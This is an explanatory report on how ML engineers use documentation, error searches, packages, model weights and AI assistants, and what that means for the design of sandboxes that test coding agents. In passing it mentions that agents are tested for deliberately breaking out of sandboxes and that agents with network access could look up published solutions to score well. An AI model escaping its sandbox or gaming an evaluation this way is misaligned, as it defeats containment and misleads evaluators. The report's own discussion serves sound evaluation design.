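# How machine learning engineers use online resources, and what that implies for AI evaluation sandboxes

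## What ML engineers look up, and what an evaluation sandbox permits

Machine learning (ML) engineers prepare data, train or adapt models, and build software around them. As they work, they fetch many online resources: documentation, answers to questions, other people's code, software libraries, trained models, datasets and replies from AI assistants. Researchers have studied how programmers use these resources, with methods ranging from search-engine logs to surveys, but they have rarely studied ML engineers in particular.

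AI developers and government institutes test coding agents on ML engineering tasks. These agents are language models that run commands and edit files over many steps with little human intervention. Each agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, and the evaluator decides what it can access from there. Without an internet connection, the agent lacks resources that most engineers have, but with full access it may find the finished solution to its test. Either choice can change the score, so anyone using the score to predict performance on real work needs to know what that work involves.

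### One task, step by step

An engineer who wants to sort a company's customer messages into complaints and everything else can start from a pretrained model, which someone else has already trained on a large body of text. The engineer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it briefly on the company's own labelled messages. Hugging Face runs a model hub (a site that hosts pretrained models for download) and maintains Transformers, a Python library for using such models. Its guide to this kind of task, *Text classification*, shows how to fine-tune DistilBERT, a fairly small language model, to label IMDb film reviews as positive or negative.

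The engineer first goes online to read that guide, and probably looks for other resources too. *Documentation of Machine Learning Software* (2020) starts from the premise that the technical level of such documentation makes users continuously look for further resources.

The engineer next installs four libraries with one command from the guide. The command fetches them from a package registry, a server from which programmers install software by name and version; for Python the usual one is PyPI. A few lines of code then download the reviews, the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model takes as input), a small program that computes accuracy, and the model's weights, the numbers set during training. An engineer with company data replaces the reviews with local files and keeps the rest. These downloads are easy to overlook because the library fetches weights automatically when the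 code names a model and keeps them in a cache folder, as Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* explains. Berman (2023) similarly observed in *Machine Learning practices and infrastructures* that all but the most rudimentary code in notebooks, the interactive documents in which many data scientists write and run code, depends on libraries that the user imports. The sources of these libraries include GitHub (a site that hosts code), PyPI and Hugging Face.

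Engineers also look things up when their code breaks. In a Hugging Face forum thread titled *Chapter 3 questions*, a user ran code for a two-label classifier and got an error because the training settings did not accept the argument `evaluation_strategy`. The corrected code in the thread differs only in calling the argument `eval_strategy`. The library's maintainers had changed the name. In *Apply deprecated evaluation_strategy*, a change request on GitHub, muellerzr (2024) expected the new name to arrive with version 4.41.0. Once the old name stopped working, earlier tutorials and forum answers that used it were out of date, and nobody could have worked out the new name from knowledge of machine learning alone.

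An engineer who pastes such an error into a search engine may land on a forum like this one, a Q&A site such as Stack Overflow, or an issue tracker, the public list of bug reports and requests attached to a code repository. The search may not turn up a fix. In *TypeError with TrainingArguments evaluation_strategy in SFTTrainer with Unsloth*, another user got the same error message in a different project, received the same advice, and replied that the new name had not helped. The other participant then suggested that the evaluation dataset might be missing, and the exchange ended without a confirmed fix.

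The engineer can also ask an AI assistant, a language model that answers questions or proposes code while a person stays in charge of each step. Every model has a training cut-off, the date after which published material is absent from its training data. If the argument was renamed after that date, the model would probably propose the old name unless it could look up the new one. Hugging Face now also encourages readers to hand over the whole job. Its *Quickstart* suggests that, instead of writing a training script, they ask a coding agent to fine-tune a vision model, with an add-on that gives the agent instructions for the library.

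### Information and artifacts

The engineer in this example fetched information and artifacts. Information is what she reads and then turns into her own work, such as the guide, the forum reply and the assistant's answer. Artifacts are files she downloads and runs or computes with, such as packages, weights and datasets. Copied code counts as information if she reads and adapts a snippet, and as an artifact if she clones and runs a whole repository.

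Without a connection, an engineer can usually find a substitute for online information. They may remember the right argument, try a few names, or find the current name in the installed library's source code. Model weights have no such substitute, because nobody can recall the tens of millions of numbers in DistilBERT, and producing comparable ones from scratch takes far more data and computing time than fine-tuning does. Packages fall in between, since a good programmer could rewrite the needed parts of a library, but few projects would accept the extra work.

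Artifacts such as models are easier to fetch in advance than solutions to errors. An engineer who knows which model she will adapt can download it and then disconnect, but she cannot predict which error messages she will need to search for later.

Some workplaces restrict internet access on the machines their engineers use. An older version of Hugging Face's *Troubleshooting* page warns that some cloud and company GPU machines are behind a firewall, so scripts that try to download weights or data hang and then time out. It suggests the library's offline mode, which uses files already on the machine. A computer without internet access is therefore not unrealistic in itself. But the engineer using it presumably has a browser on a second screen, so she can still read online while the firewall blocks her training script's downloads.

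### What a sandbox is and who sets its limits

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, released a set of sandboxing tools in August 2025. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes sandboxes as isolated environments for testing and monitoring AI behaviour. The language model runs outside the sandbox. When the model issues a command, AISI's evaluation software, Inspect, runs it inside the sandbox. An agent can therefore work in a sandbox with no internet access even though its model runs in a distant data centre.

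Evaluators have several reasons for the arrangement. AISI's main current concern is that an agent might damage infrastructure by accident, but it also tests whether agents can break out on purpose, and it introduced a benchmark for this in March 2026. Sandboxes also make runs reproducible, according to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), so an evaluator can diagnose a failure and roll it back.

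The remaining reason, and the one most related to online resources, is to prevent answer lookup, which means finding a task's published solution during the evaluation. *RecreationWorld* (2026) has agents rebuild a piece of software while seeing only its running interface. With an open network, an agent could download the original source code, and the task would test copying instead of reconstruction. Closing the network doesn't prevent contamination, in which the solution was already in the model's training data and raises the score from memory, so *RecreationWorld* audits possible exposure during training separately.

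AISI sorts isolation along three axes: the tools a model may use, the barrier between the sandbox and the host machine, and the network. The host barrier protects the evaluator's computers and should make little difference to how an agent trains a classifier, but the tools and network determine much of what the agent can do. An evaluator of ML tasks has to decide whether the agent can access the network at all, install packages, download model weights, search the web, or ask another model for help. In MLE-bench, a set of 75 ML competitions, Chan and colleagues (2024) installed useful packages beforehand and forbade agents to view solutions online or call another language model.

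An evaluator can also give agents partial access to online resources. An allow-list names the addresses a sandbox may reach and blocks all others. A frozen mirror is a local copy of a package registry, model hub or set of web pages as it stood on a fixed date. *FutureSim* (2026), which tests how well agents forecast world events, uses both. Its agents can reach only the addresses of the companies that serve the models. They also get a local collection of news articles that ends at the simulated date, so they can do research without reading about the event they are supposed to predict. Forecasting is very different from ML engineering, but the same technique could keep a package registry as it stood on a chosen date.

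The table compares the engineer's five uses of the internet with these settings and lists what could replace each use if the evaluator blocks internet access.

| Engineer's step | Kind of resource | Sandbox setting | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading documentation | Information | Web access or search | Saved pages; what the model remembers from training |
| Searching an error message | Information | Web access or search | Source code of the installed library; trial and error |
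| Installing a library | Artifact | Package installation | Packages installed beforehand; a frozen mirror |
| Downloading weights | Artifact | Model downloads | Weights copied in beforehand |
| Asking an AI assistant | Information | Calls to other models | The agent's own reasoning |

### Fidelity

Fidelity is how closely the conditions of an evaluation match those of the particular kind of work it represents. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) defines an AI sandbox as a "bounded, instrumented assurance environment", which provides evidence as well as containment. It also notes that testing guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology connects a measurement to its context of use. For example, a sandbox with no web access might represent the work of an engineer on a locked-down network well but that of an engineer at a start-up poorly.

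If a sandbox score is meant to predict how an agent would do at real ML engineering, the sandbox has to match real practice wherever a mismatch would change the score. Matching every setting exactly is neither possible nor necessary. A mismatch can lower the score or raise it. An agent that has to fine-tune a classifier but cannot obtain pretrained weights may fail for lack of something it would have at a company. An agent that can search the open web for a well-known competition may succeed by finding a published solution, which a company's own problem would not have.

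Agents also differ from people, so results from a sandbox that simply copies an engineer's conditions are hard to interpret. A language model has already learned from a great deal of public documentation during training, so losing web access may hurt its performance less than a person's. But it may hurt the model more when a library has renamed an argument, because the model may readily write the old name and, without documentation, can learn the new one only from the error message and the installed files. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on how much the relevant libraries have changed since the model's training cut-off.

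### What each kind of evidence can show

Evidence of real practice has to come from studies of programmers, which use several methods that answer different questions. Logs record behaviour, but they seldom reveal why somebody searched or whether the result helped. *Analyzing Web Search Behavior for Software Engineering Tasks* (2019) drew on millions of Bing queries, and a newer source is conversations with AI, such as the 11,579 programming sessions in *Programming by Chat* (2026). Posts on Q&A sites show unmet needs, since people tend to ask in public when other sources have failed them, but questions that the documentation answered don't appear there. *One Documentation Does Not Fit All* (2025) calls mining Stack Overflow for such pain points an established design. Surveys reach many people at once and collect what they report about themselves. *A Call for Critically Rethinking and Reforming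 Data Analysis* (2025) recommends them for spotting trends, though they give less depth, and *Empirical Formal Methods* (2022) adds that researchers can hardly control the subjectivity of the answers. Experiments measure the effect of a resource by giving it to some participants and withholding it from others, but they usually use short tasks in a setting that differs from a real workplace.

What people report can differ from what they do. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed two years of logs from 800 users of JetBrains programming editors, half of whom used the company's AI assistant, and also surveyed 62 professional developers. The number of times programmers returned to the editor from another window, such as a browser, grew by about 6.4 a month among users of the assistant and fell by about 7.6 a month among the others. Yet 53.2% of survey respondents said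 that AI tools had not changed how often they switched context, and the rest split almost evenly between more and less.

The contrast is only suggestive. The survey and the logs drew on separate samples. The "non-users" in the logs had never used JetBrains's own assistant, but they could have had ChatGPT, the most common tool in the survey, open in a browser. A count of returns to the editor also doesn't show where the programmer had been.

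A larger problem, which affects nearly all of the evidence, is that few studies observe ML engineers directly. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) interviewed 18 people who described themselves as ML engineers, and its researchers believed they were the first to study how ML systems are run from these engineers' point of view. In an earlier interview study that they discuss, only two of eight participants had "machine learning engineer" or "deep learning engineer" in their job titles. Even the 18 interviews in the 2024 study concern how engineers keep models working in production, and they rely on the engineers' own accounts of their work. Berman turned to forum questions partly because it is hard to directly observe people who use digital infrastructure. His final collection holds 21,555 questions about ML and notebooks, but anyone, including students,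 can post on those forums.

Most of what researchers know about the use of online resources therefore concerns programmers in general. Some of it should apply to ML engineers, who face unfamiliar errors and need libraries much like other programmers. It applies less well to pretrained weights and public datasets, which many programmers never download but which the classifier in the example needs from the first hour.

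## Observed behaviour: laboratory sessions, search logs and records of AI use

Researchers can study what programmers look up by watching a few of them work or by analysing thousands of people's queries in a search tool's logs. Brandt, Guo and colleagues used both methods in *Two Studies of Opportunistic Programming* (2009). They watched students build a website, which is quite different from training a classifier, and the larger studies that followed seldom single out ML engineers either. Even so, the studies together show how often programmers go online while they work, for how long, and why.

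### A chat room in 135 minutes

For the first study, 20 Stanford students each built a web chat room. They had programmed for 8.3 years on average, but only one had worked as a professional developer for more than a year, and 13 rated themselves novices in at least one of the required technologies. They could use any resources, including any code on the internet. Three researchers watched each student, recorded the screen, and asked questions such as why the student had chosen a particular site.

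Finished chat rooms were easy to find online, so the researchers added the unusual requirement that the page show only the last ten messages. Students then had to do some programming even if they downloaded an existing application, as three did. Evaluators of coding agents face the same problem when agents look up answers. The researchers addressed it by changing the task and leaving the network open.

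On average, the students spent 25.5 of the 135 minutes (19%) online, in 18 separate visits, or about one every seven and a half minutes. The heaviest user spent roughly ten times as long online as the lightest. Half of the 360 visits lasted less than 47 seconds and together took up only 14% of the time online, while the longest tenth took up 41%.

The 19% is the share of their time that the students spent on the web. It doesn't show how much they needed the web, because a ten-second search can save an hour of guessing and no students worked offline for comparison.

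The students copied and pasted about a third of their projects' code from web pages. A student might copy a hundred lines in all, about ten at a time and from many places. The researchers had told the students to treat the task as a hobby project, and people may copy more freely for a hobby than for an employer, so the proportion could be lower in professional work.

### Learning, clarifying and reminding

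The visits differed in length because the students went online for different reasons. Brandt and colleagues described three, which they saw as points on a spectrum.

| | Learning | Clarifying | Reminding |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the programmer lacks | An unfamiliar concept | The way to carry out a familiar idea in this language | A detail not worth memorising |
| Time online | Tens of minutes | About a minute | Less than a minute |
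| Example of a search | "ajax tutorial" | "javascript timer" | "mysql fetch array" |
| Pages visited | Tutorials and how-to articles | Documentation, blog posts, articles | Documentation, or only the snippets on the results page |
| Code copied | Dozens of lines, tested at once | Several lines, often trusted without a test | Varies |

One student wanted to update part of a web page without reloading it but did not know that programmers call this AJAX. He described the problem in plain words, saw the term in the results, and searched again with it. Students seldom read a tutorial from start to finish. One copied four lines he did not fully understand, deleted two, renamed the variables and ran the result, all within 90 seconds.

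The published totals work out to an average of less than six minutes for even the longest tenth of visits. A student who spent "tens of minutes" learning a new concept therefore presumably did so over several visits, coding in between.

Students who were clarifying knew what they wanted but not what it was called. Several searched for "javascript thread". JavaScript has no explicit threads, but a forum or blog post soon led them to `setInterval`, which does a similar job. Students also searched for the full text of error messages. One found a message board that showed the faulty code next to a corrected version, and fixed his bug without fully understanding the cause. The engineer whose training script rejects `evaluation_strategy` is in the same position, because she only needs the new name.

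Lookups for a reminder were even shorter. A student who knew the database language SQL well but had forgotten where to put a `LIMIT` clause found the answer and returned to his code within ten seconds. Another copied the same six lines for connecting to a database from the official documentation whenever he needed them, and had never bothered to learn them because he knew they would always be there.

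These purposes are not specific to websites, and an ML engineer who forgets the order of a function's arguments will behave much like the student with the `LIMIT` clause. The share of lookups for each purpose may well differ, however. A coding agent's needs probably differ more, since its model has learned common syntax in training but not libraries newer than its training cut-off. An agent without web access would then lose little from missing the frequent, short lookups but might lose a great deal from missing the rare, long ones.

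### A month of searches for one framework

The second study tested whether the same purposes appear outside the laboratory. It used the July 2008 logs of a search portal that Adobe ran for programmers using Flex, its framework for building web applications. The logs held 101,289 queries from 24,293 internet addresses, and the researchers treated each address as one programmer. They grouped the queries into sessions, starting a new session after any gap of more than six minutes.

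They then picked 19 people who had used the portal at least ten times that month, read 300 of their sessions, and judged whether the person in each was learning or being reminded. They dropped the middle category, clarifying, because the logs gave too little context to recognise it. They also set aside 48 sessions that were unclear or mixed up. Of the remaining 252, 196 (78%) looked like reminders and 56 (22%) like learning.

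Half of the learning sessions began with a query in plain English, compared with about a third of the reminder sessions. The official reference for Flex's API received 31% of clicks in reminder sessions and 10% in learning sessions. Both differences match the laboratory results, but the comparison is partly circular, because the researchers had judged a person's purpose partly from how specific the query was and which pages the person opened. Contrary to prediction, people who were learning did not reword their queries before looking at results significantly more often than people who wanted a reminder.

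The 78% figure is also for regular users of one framework, who have presumably learned its basics already. Someone new to a library would do more learning, and ML engineers may have to learn new libraries fairly often.

### What people ask general search engines

Most programmers use an ordinary search engine rather than a portal for a single framework. In *What do developers search for on the web?*, Xia, Bao and colleagues (2017) collected the search logs of 60 developers, interviewed 12 and ran a survey on how frequent and difficult each kind of search was. They sorted the searches into 34 tasks. According to Hassan, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Software Exceptions in the Field using Search Logs*, learning about new topics was the most frequent task, followed by debugging errors.

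*Evaluating How Developers Use General-Purpose Web-Search for Code Retrieval* (Rahman, Barson and colleagues, 2018) compared developers' searches about code with their other searches. It used logs of 149,610 Google queries made between December 2014 and January 2016 by 310 developers who had installed a browser plugin that tracked their web use. Later papers, among them *Analyzing Web Search Behavior for Software Engineering Tasks*, mistakenly describe them as Google developers, but Google was only their search engine.

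Rahman and colleagues separated queries about code from other queries by scoring each word based on how often it served as a topic label on Stack Overflow. By this measure, 59% of the queries were about code. People reworded 35% of these, compared with 17% of other queries. Search tasks about code took a median of 2 minutes 53 seconds, compared with 1 minute 35 seconds for other tasks. The researchers concluded that a general search engine works less well for code, but the gap could also arise because programming questions are harder.

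They also sorted 178 of the code queries by type. Debugging queries tended to be longer than the rest, because some developers paste in the whole error message, but people spent less time on them and visited fewer sites. The researchers suggest that such specific queries match only a few documents, perhaps a single Stack Overflow discussion, so developers either find a relevant page quickly or have nothing to read.

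These developers were probably far from ML work. Their code queries included C# 6,274 times and Python, the language of the Transformers library, only 192 times. About 20% of the code queries included the name of a programming language. *Googling for Software Development* (Ghosh, 2021) reviews a larger analysis of 1.3 million queries, 54.5% of which referred to a language or a software technology. That category is wider because it includes technologies other than languages.

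#### Searches by purpose

*Analyzing Web Search Behavior for Software Engineering Tasks* covers a much broader population, anyone in the United States who used Bing in English during the first half of May 2020. For this study, Microsoft researchers trained a classifier to identify software-related queries, which made up 2.1% of the queries in one million search sessions. They used keyword rules to sort six million software-related queries by purpose. They counted a search as successful if the user stayed on the last page clicked for more than 30 seconds, and they estimated effort from the average time spent on the pages clicked.

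| Purpose of the search | Share of queries | Success rate | Effort (installing = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging an error | 21.5% | 49.0% | 11.3 |
| Finding out how to do a specific task | 19.0% | 51.3% | 21.5 |
| Learning about a topic | 18.5% | 50.2% | 10.1 |
| Looking up part of an API | 17.7% | 49.7% | 34.0 |
| Installing software | 12.0% | 46.1% | 1 |
| Reaching a known site | 11.3% | 41.6% | 15.8 |

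Debugging was the most common purpose by a small margin, though the order of the rules may have contributed to this. The rules for debugging words ran before any others, and "not" was one of those words, so a question that contained both "how" and "not" counted as debugging. In a hand check of 200 queries, the rules gave the right purpose 93.5% of the time.

The effort column is harder to trust. An engineer who keeps the right page of documentation open while she writes code appears to make a great effort, which may explain why API lookups rank so high. Elsewhere the same researchers treat a longer time on a page as a sign of success. People spent about 270 seconds on the pages they reached through a software search and 308 seconds after other searches, and the researchers took the shorter time as a sign that software searches succeed less often. Under the 30-second rule, the search of the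 student who found the place for his `LIMIT` clause in ten seconds would count as a failure.

Even the success rates near 50% probably leave out many searches. In the one million sessions, each software query led on average to only 0.22 clicks that kept the user on the page for more than 30 seconds. A 50% success rate fits that figure only if the researchers calculated it from queries that had already led to a click.

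About 14% of installation queries came after a debugging query, and the researchers infer that people had fixed their errors by installing missing packages. An agent that cannot install packages would lose this way of fixing errors, even if its evaluator sees installation only as preparation for the task.

Some of the searches came from people who work with ML. The researchers' examples include "keras vs pytorch", which compares two libraries for building neural networks, and "reshape pandas", about a library for handling tables of data. Other examples, such as "install zoom app" and "typing test", could come from people who have never written code, so the shares cover a mix of people whom no one can separate by occupation.

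#### Searches for error messages

Hassan and colleagues come closer to ML work because they report on Python separately. They took a random sample of five billion Bing queries from June and July 2019 and kept those that mentioned errors or exceptions (errors that stop a program unless the code handles them) and had led to at least one click. They then trained a model to find the name or number of the error in each query.

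People searched for Python exceptions more than Java or C# exceptions, and the most searched exception was `TypeError`. Python raises it when code applies an operation to the wrong type of object or passes a function an argument it doesn't accept, as in the forum threads about `evaluation_strategy`. Searches about Python exceptions took 169 seconds on average, against about 161 for Java and C#. They also had the highest success rate by the 30-second rule, 61% against 54% for C#.

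The Python error with the lowest success rate was `ConnectionError`. The researchers note that this error depends on the network as well as the code. An engineer behind a company firewall might see it when her script tries to download model weights, and she can't look up her employer's network configuration on the web.

For all three languages, people who searched for an exception clicked on Stack Overflow more than on any other site. For Python, it received about 36 times as many clicks as the official Python forum. In 2019, programmers with an error message mostly read other programmers' answers to someone else's question. ML engineers who write Python probably did the same, although the logs do not identify who was searching.

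The studies disagree about which kind of search is most common largely because they use different categories. Debugging is the most common on Bing, learning among the 60 developers, and reminding on the Flex portal. The Bing study had no category for reminders, so it would have counted the student's search about `ORDER BY` as an API lookup or a how-to question. A firmer result is that error messages rank near the top in every study that gives them their own category.

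### Searching a company's own code

Programmers in large companies also search code that never appears on the public web. Google keeps most of its source code in one repository, which its staff search with an internal tool, Code Search. *How Developers Search for Code* (Sadowski, Stolee and Elbaum, 2015) followed 27 Google developers for two weeks. The researchers used a browser extension to ask the developers what they were trying to find out when they opened the tool, then matched the answers with the tool's logs.

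Developers averaged 5.3 search sessions and 12 queries each per weekday. The median was 6 queries, because a few people searched far more than the rest. Half of the sessions lasted less than a minute and a half. In 259 written answers, developers most often wanted example code (33.5%), and most of these developers already had the name of the function or class and needed to know how to call it. A further 26% wanted to read or explore code, and 16% wanted to know why code behaved as it did or what a change would affect. Sessions with many clicks were typically associated with code review, in which a developer checks a colleague's changes.

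In 61% of survey responses, developers said they were searching code they already knew at least somewhat. An agent can search familiar code in the same way without internet access if the evaluator has put the code in the sandbox. But many ML evaluation tasks may come with little code to search, whereas a new engineer at an established company can look at how her colleagues trained their last model. A sandboxed agent could therefore lack a resource that the engineer would have even without the public web.

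*10 Years Later* (Stolee, Welp and colleagues, 2025) repeated the study at a much larger scale, with 30 months of logs from over 100,000 users. The average was about 7 queries per person per working day, compared with 12 in the older study. The researchers do not think this shows a decline in searching, because the 27 developers in the older study had volunteered and mostly knew the researchers, while the new logs include anyone who used the tool even once in a quarter. Someone who averaged 12 queries would be at about the 81st percentile of the new distribution.

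The reasons for searching did change. Of 1,286 survey responses, 37% were about reading or exploring code, up from 26% in the older study, and 28% were about finding examples, down from 34%. Questions about why something was failing fell from 16% to 9%. Part of the shift may come from the timing of the surveys. The older one appeared before a search, but the new one appeared only after someone had clicked on a result. In the older study, developers looking for a suitable library often read the results and clicked on nothing. The new survey would have missed these developers, who wanted examples.

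### What the logs leave out

A query seldom shows why someone searched. The Flex researchers could not determine the purpose of 28 of 300 sessions, even after reading each person's whole search history. The people who labelled Bing queries by hand disagreed over some that were too short to interpret, such as "xml dat". Only the studies that asked programmers directly, in the laboratory or through Google's pop-up survey, recorded their own reasons for searching.

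Logs also don't reliably show whether a search succeeded. A click doesn't mean that the page helped, and a search without a click may have succeeded if the answer was on the results page. Stolee and colleagues therefore asked people whether they had got what they wanted. Of the 583 who answered, 49% said completely, 19% said partially, 2% said no, and 31% were still working. But the question appeared only after a click, so people who found nothing worth opening never saw it.

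Many lookups never reach a search engine. The students in the laboratory kept documentation open in browser tabs and often went straight to it for a reminder, although they almost always began with a search when they wanted to learn something. Search logs therefore undercount reminders especially. They also miss every question that a programmer answers by asking a colleague, consulting a book, or reading the source code of an installed library. Brandt and colleagues note that interrupting a colleague is more disruptive than searching the web but may produce much better information.

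For ML engineers, the largest omission from these logs is probably artifacts such as packages and model weights. An engineer who installs a library with one command, or whose script downloads the weights of DistilBERT, fetches hundreds of megabytes without typing a query, and none of these logs would show it. The Bing logs do contain queries about installing software, but these come from people who needed help or a download page. An engineer who already knows the package's name has no reason to search for it.

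The search studies therefore support letting an agent look up documentation and error messages if its sandbox is meant to represent ordinary programming. They contain almost no evidence on how often ML engineers download models or datasets, so that evidence has to come from other sources.

### After AI assistants arrived

Almost all of these logs predate the AI assistants that programmers use today. The Flex queries date from 2008, the web searches of the 310 developers end in January 2016, and the two sets of Bing logs come from 2019 and 2020. An engineer can now paste an error message into an assistant instead of Bing, along with the code that caused it.

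The exception is Google's record of Code Search use, which runs from January 2022 to mid-2024. Programmers began to adopt tools such as GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT during this period, but Code Search use hardly changed, averaging 7.0 queries per person per working day in 2022, 7.2 in 2023 and 7.1 in 2024. Stolee and colleagues conclude that code search remains critical to software development even when programmers have AI support.

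The steady average is weaker evidence about use of the public web. Code Search covers Google's private code, which a public assistant had presumably never seen and could not explain. Assistants would probably first replace searches for public documentation and common error messages, which Code Search does not record. The average could also hide two changes that cancel out, if developers now ask an assistant for examples but search more often to check the code it writes. The surveys cannot show whether this happened, because the researchers ran them between July 2022 and January 2023, when, by their account, language models were not yet part of developers' work at Google. The decline in searches for examples must therefore have other causes.

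The JetBrains logs that Sergeyuk and colleagues analysed give no sign that assistants keep programmers inside the editor, but they don't record where people went. Conversations with assistants, such as those in *Programming by Chat*, can reveal more about purpose than search logs, because people often explain to an assistant what they are trying to do but would type only four or five words into a search engine. The conversations don't record whether someone then checks the reply against the documentation in another tab. To measure how far assistants have replaced the web, researchers would need to record the same people's assistant conversations and web use, ideally with the screen recordings and questions that the Stanford study used.

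AI assistants and agents also make the older methods less reliable. The Bing researchers removed automated traffic from their logs because they wanted to study people, and the Google researchers describe their figures as covering human-written queries. The same filters would now discard searches that an agent runs for an engineer, making it seem that she had stopped looking things up.

None of these studies counts how often agents themselves search the web, fetch pages or install packages. Evaluators are well placed to do this because their software runs every command the agent issues and can store it with its output. This record would show the error that led to a search and whether the agent's next attempt worked, which the researchers at Bing could only guess from time spent on a page. The record would still depend on the sandbox, because an agent that knows it has no connection may never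 try to search, and its record would then look the same as that of an agent that didn't need to.

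## Questions ML developers post on Stack Overflow and GitHub

When searching fails, programmers can post a question publicly. Stack Overflow and GitHub keep each question with its replies and dates, so researchers can collect thousands without recruiting anybody. Researchers can rarely tell from search logs whether someone works on ML, but a person who asks why a TensorFlow model won't train is at least trying to do ML, perhaps as a student.

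### How researchers mine posts

In *Why is Developing Machine Learning Applications Challenging?*, Alshangiti, Liu and colleagues (2019) used the tags people attach to their Stack Overflow questions to find 86,983 questions about ML, posted by 50,630 people between July 2008 and June 2018. They started from the tag `machine-learning`, looked at the 25 tags that most often appeared with it, and kept those that people use only for ML. They repeated this until they had 50 tags.

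Searching by tag can also bring in irrelevant posts. For *What Challenges Do Developers Face in AI Agent Systems?*, Asgari, Panichella and colleagues (2025) looked for questions about building AI agents and found 1,047 tags that appeared alongside `agent`. For each tag, they calculated what share of its posts concerned AI agents and what share of all AI agent posts carried it. They kept 15 tags, most of which scored high enough on both measures. They still had to remove posts about the "agents" that run build jobs on servers and about agents in reinforcement learning.

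Researchers then sort the posts. Two or more people can read each post and label it independently. They usually report their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if they agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 if they always agree. This takes time, so researchers label a sample. For larger collections they use a topic model, most often latent Dirichlet allocation, which treats each post as a mixture of topics and each topic as a group of words that tend to occur together. The researchers choose the number of topics, read some posts from each topic, and name it. Asgari and colleagues tried 5 to 20 topics and settled on seven, partly because the words within each topic fitted together best. Like many others, they deleted code blocks first. This may remove the most specific part of a question, because programmers often paste error messages into code blocks.

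Researchers compare topics by their share of posts, how many of their questions lack an accepted answer (the reply the asker marks as the solution), and how long an accepted answer takes to arrive. These measures can rank the same topics very differently.

### Where in the work people get stuck

*What Do Developers Ask About ML Libraries?* (Islam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) covers ten libraries with 48,123 questions between them. It analyzes the 3,243 questions with a score (upvotes minus downvotes) of at least five. Three doctoral students with ML experience read each of these questions and assigned it to a stage of ML work, with a kappa above 0.9 for each pair of students. The table gives the results for the median library and the three libraries with the most questions in the sample.

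| Stage | Median of ten libraries | TensorFlow | scikit-learn | Keras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing data | 20% | 16% | 26% | 16% |
| Choosing and building a model | 27% | 27% | 25% | 28% |
| Training | 18% | 21% | 18% | 25% |
| Evaluation | 6% | 9% | 9% | 8% |
| Tuning settings | 1% | 1% | 4% | 0% |
| Prediction | 5% | 4% | 7% | 10% |
| Outside ML, such as installation | 16% | 20% | 11% | 13% |

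Preparing data, building a model and training it accounted for about two thirds of the questions about each of the three libraries. The largest topic was model creation (writing the code that defines a model), with a median of 23% of questions. Some errors recurred across libraries, such as shape mismatches, where the data's dimensions differ from those a network layer requires. Shape mismatches accounted for 5.5% of Keras questions.

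The model creation figure probably applies less well to an engineer who fine-tunes DistilBERT, because the library already supplies the model's structure. The latest posts are from March 2018, when starting from a pretrained language model was much less common.

Islam and colleagues call model creation the most difficult stage based on how many questions it attracts, but a stage can attract many questions simply because everyone has to go through it. Alshangiti and colleagues looked at questions without an accepted answer. They labelled 684 questions from 50 people, each of whom had asked at least ten about ML. Roughly half of the unanswered questions concerned either data preparation or a combined category of deployment and environment setup, which includes installation and memory problems. They also ran a topic model on all 86,983 questions, and the topics that most often lacked an accepted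 answer were again mainly about setup and deployment, such as installing TensorFlow or saving a model. The differences between topics were modest, however, with most rates fairly close to 60%.

The two studies disagree partly because Islam and colleagues classed installation and dependency problems as outside ML, so they could not have found setup to be a difficult stage of ML work. Also, an obscure conflict between two package versions may interest only the person who has it, so a question about it may not score highly.

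Evaluators often set up the sandbox environment for the agent. If they install every package in compatible versions, the agent skips a stage where many people get stuck, and its score only measures work done after setup.

### The wait for an answer

ML questions on Stack Overflow are harder to get answered than programming questions in general. On average, 61% of the questions under an ML tag had no accepted answer, compared with 48% in a baseline of 5,000 tags that Alshangiti and colleagues drew from the whole site. The median wait for an answer was 230 minutes for ML and 19 minutes for web development. Some people never mark a good reply as accepted, so the researchers also counted questions with no replies, which were also more common in ML.

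They attribute the gap partly to a shortage of experts, having found fewer in ML than in web development by two methods. They scored people by whom they had helped, giving more credit for answering someone who answers others, and they judged the expertise of 50 people from each field by hand. *Math is a pain!* (Fang and Huang, 2024) also starts from the observation that ML attracts less engagement on Stack Overflow than other topics, and uses 22 hours of interviews and 131 survey responses to find out why.

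Most of the questions did not require much theory. Alshangiti and colleagues labelled 684 of them and found that 66% needed only knowledge of how to implement something with a library, 31% needed only an understanding of ML concepts, and 3% needed both. Questions that needed both were the least likely to get an accepted answer, with 71% never getting one.

Because the median wait for an answer is almost four hours, asking a question would be of little use to an agent on a short evaluation, even if the evaluator allowed it to post publicly. Reading old questions and their answers takes seconds, so an evaluator could provide most of what Stack Overflow offers through a frozen mirror, without giving the agent internet access.

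### Questions from people who had read the documentation

If two thirds of ML questions need only knowledge of a library, better documentation might prevent many of them. *One Documentation Does Not Fit All* tested part of this idea on TensorFlow. The researchers read 1,000 random questions tagged both TensorFlow and Python and found 124 about documentation. They then searched the other 44,866 for words such as "tutorial" and "guide", read 2,000 of the matches, and found 281 more.

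Two annotators sorted these 405 questions by problem, cause and the document they concerned. Errors and exceptions were the most common problem (24.9%), followed by model creation (9.1%) and parameter selection (8.6%). Two thirds of the questions concerned TensorFlow's official tutorials. The most common cause (64.3%) was that the examples did not cover the user's case. One user, for example, wanted to switch between training and validation data of different shapes, but TensorFlow's guide showed only how to switch between datasets of the same shape. Unclear text caused another 28.0%.

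The 64.3% figure covers only questions about documentation, which made up about one in eight of the random sample. It also excludes everyone whose problem the tutorials solved. But the finding probably applies to ML engineers, who often have to adapt a tutorial to company data that differs from the tutorial's dataset. An agent with only saved documentation would have the same examples and gaps, and might need another user's question to learn about a case the documentation leaves out.

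Only 0.5% of the questions, or about two, came from a contradiction between the documentation and the code. Outdated documentation may be a more common problem than this figure suggests, because someone who follows an old tutorial and gets an error that `evaluation_strategy` is not a valid argument will probably search for the error message and never mention the tutorial.

### Issues in AI repositories

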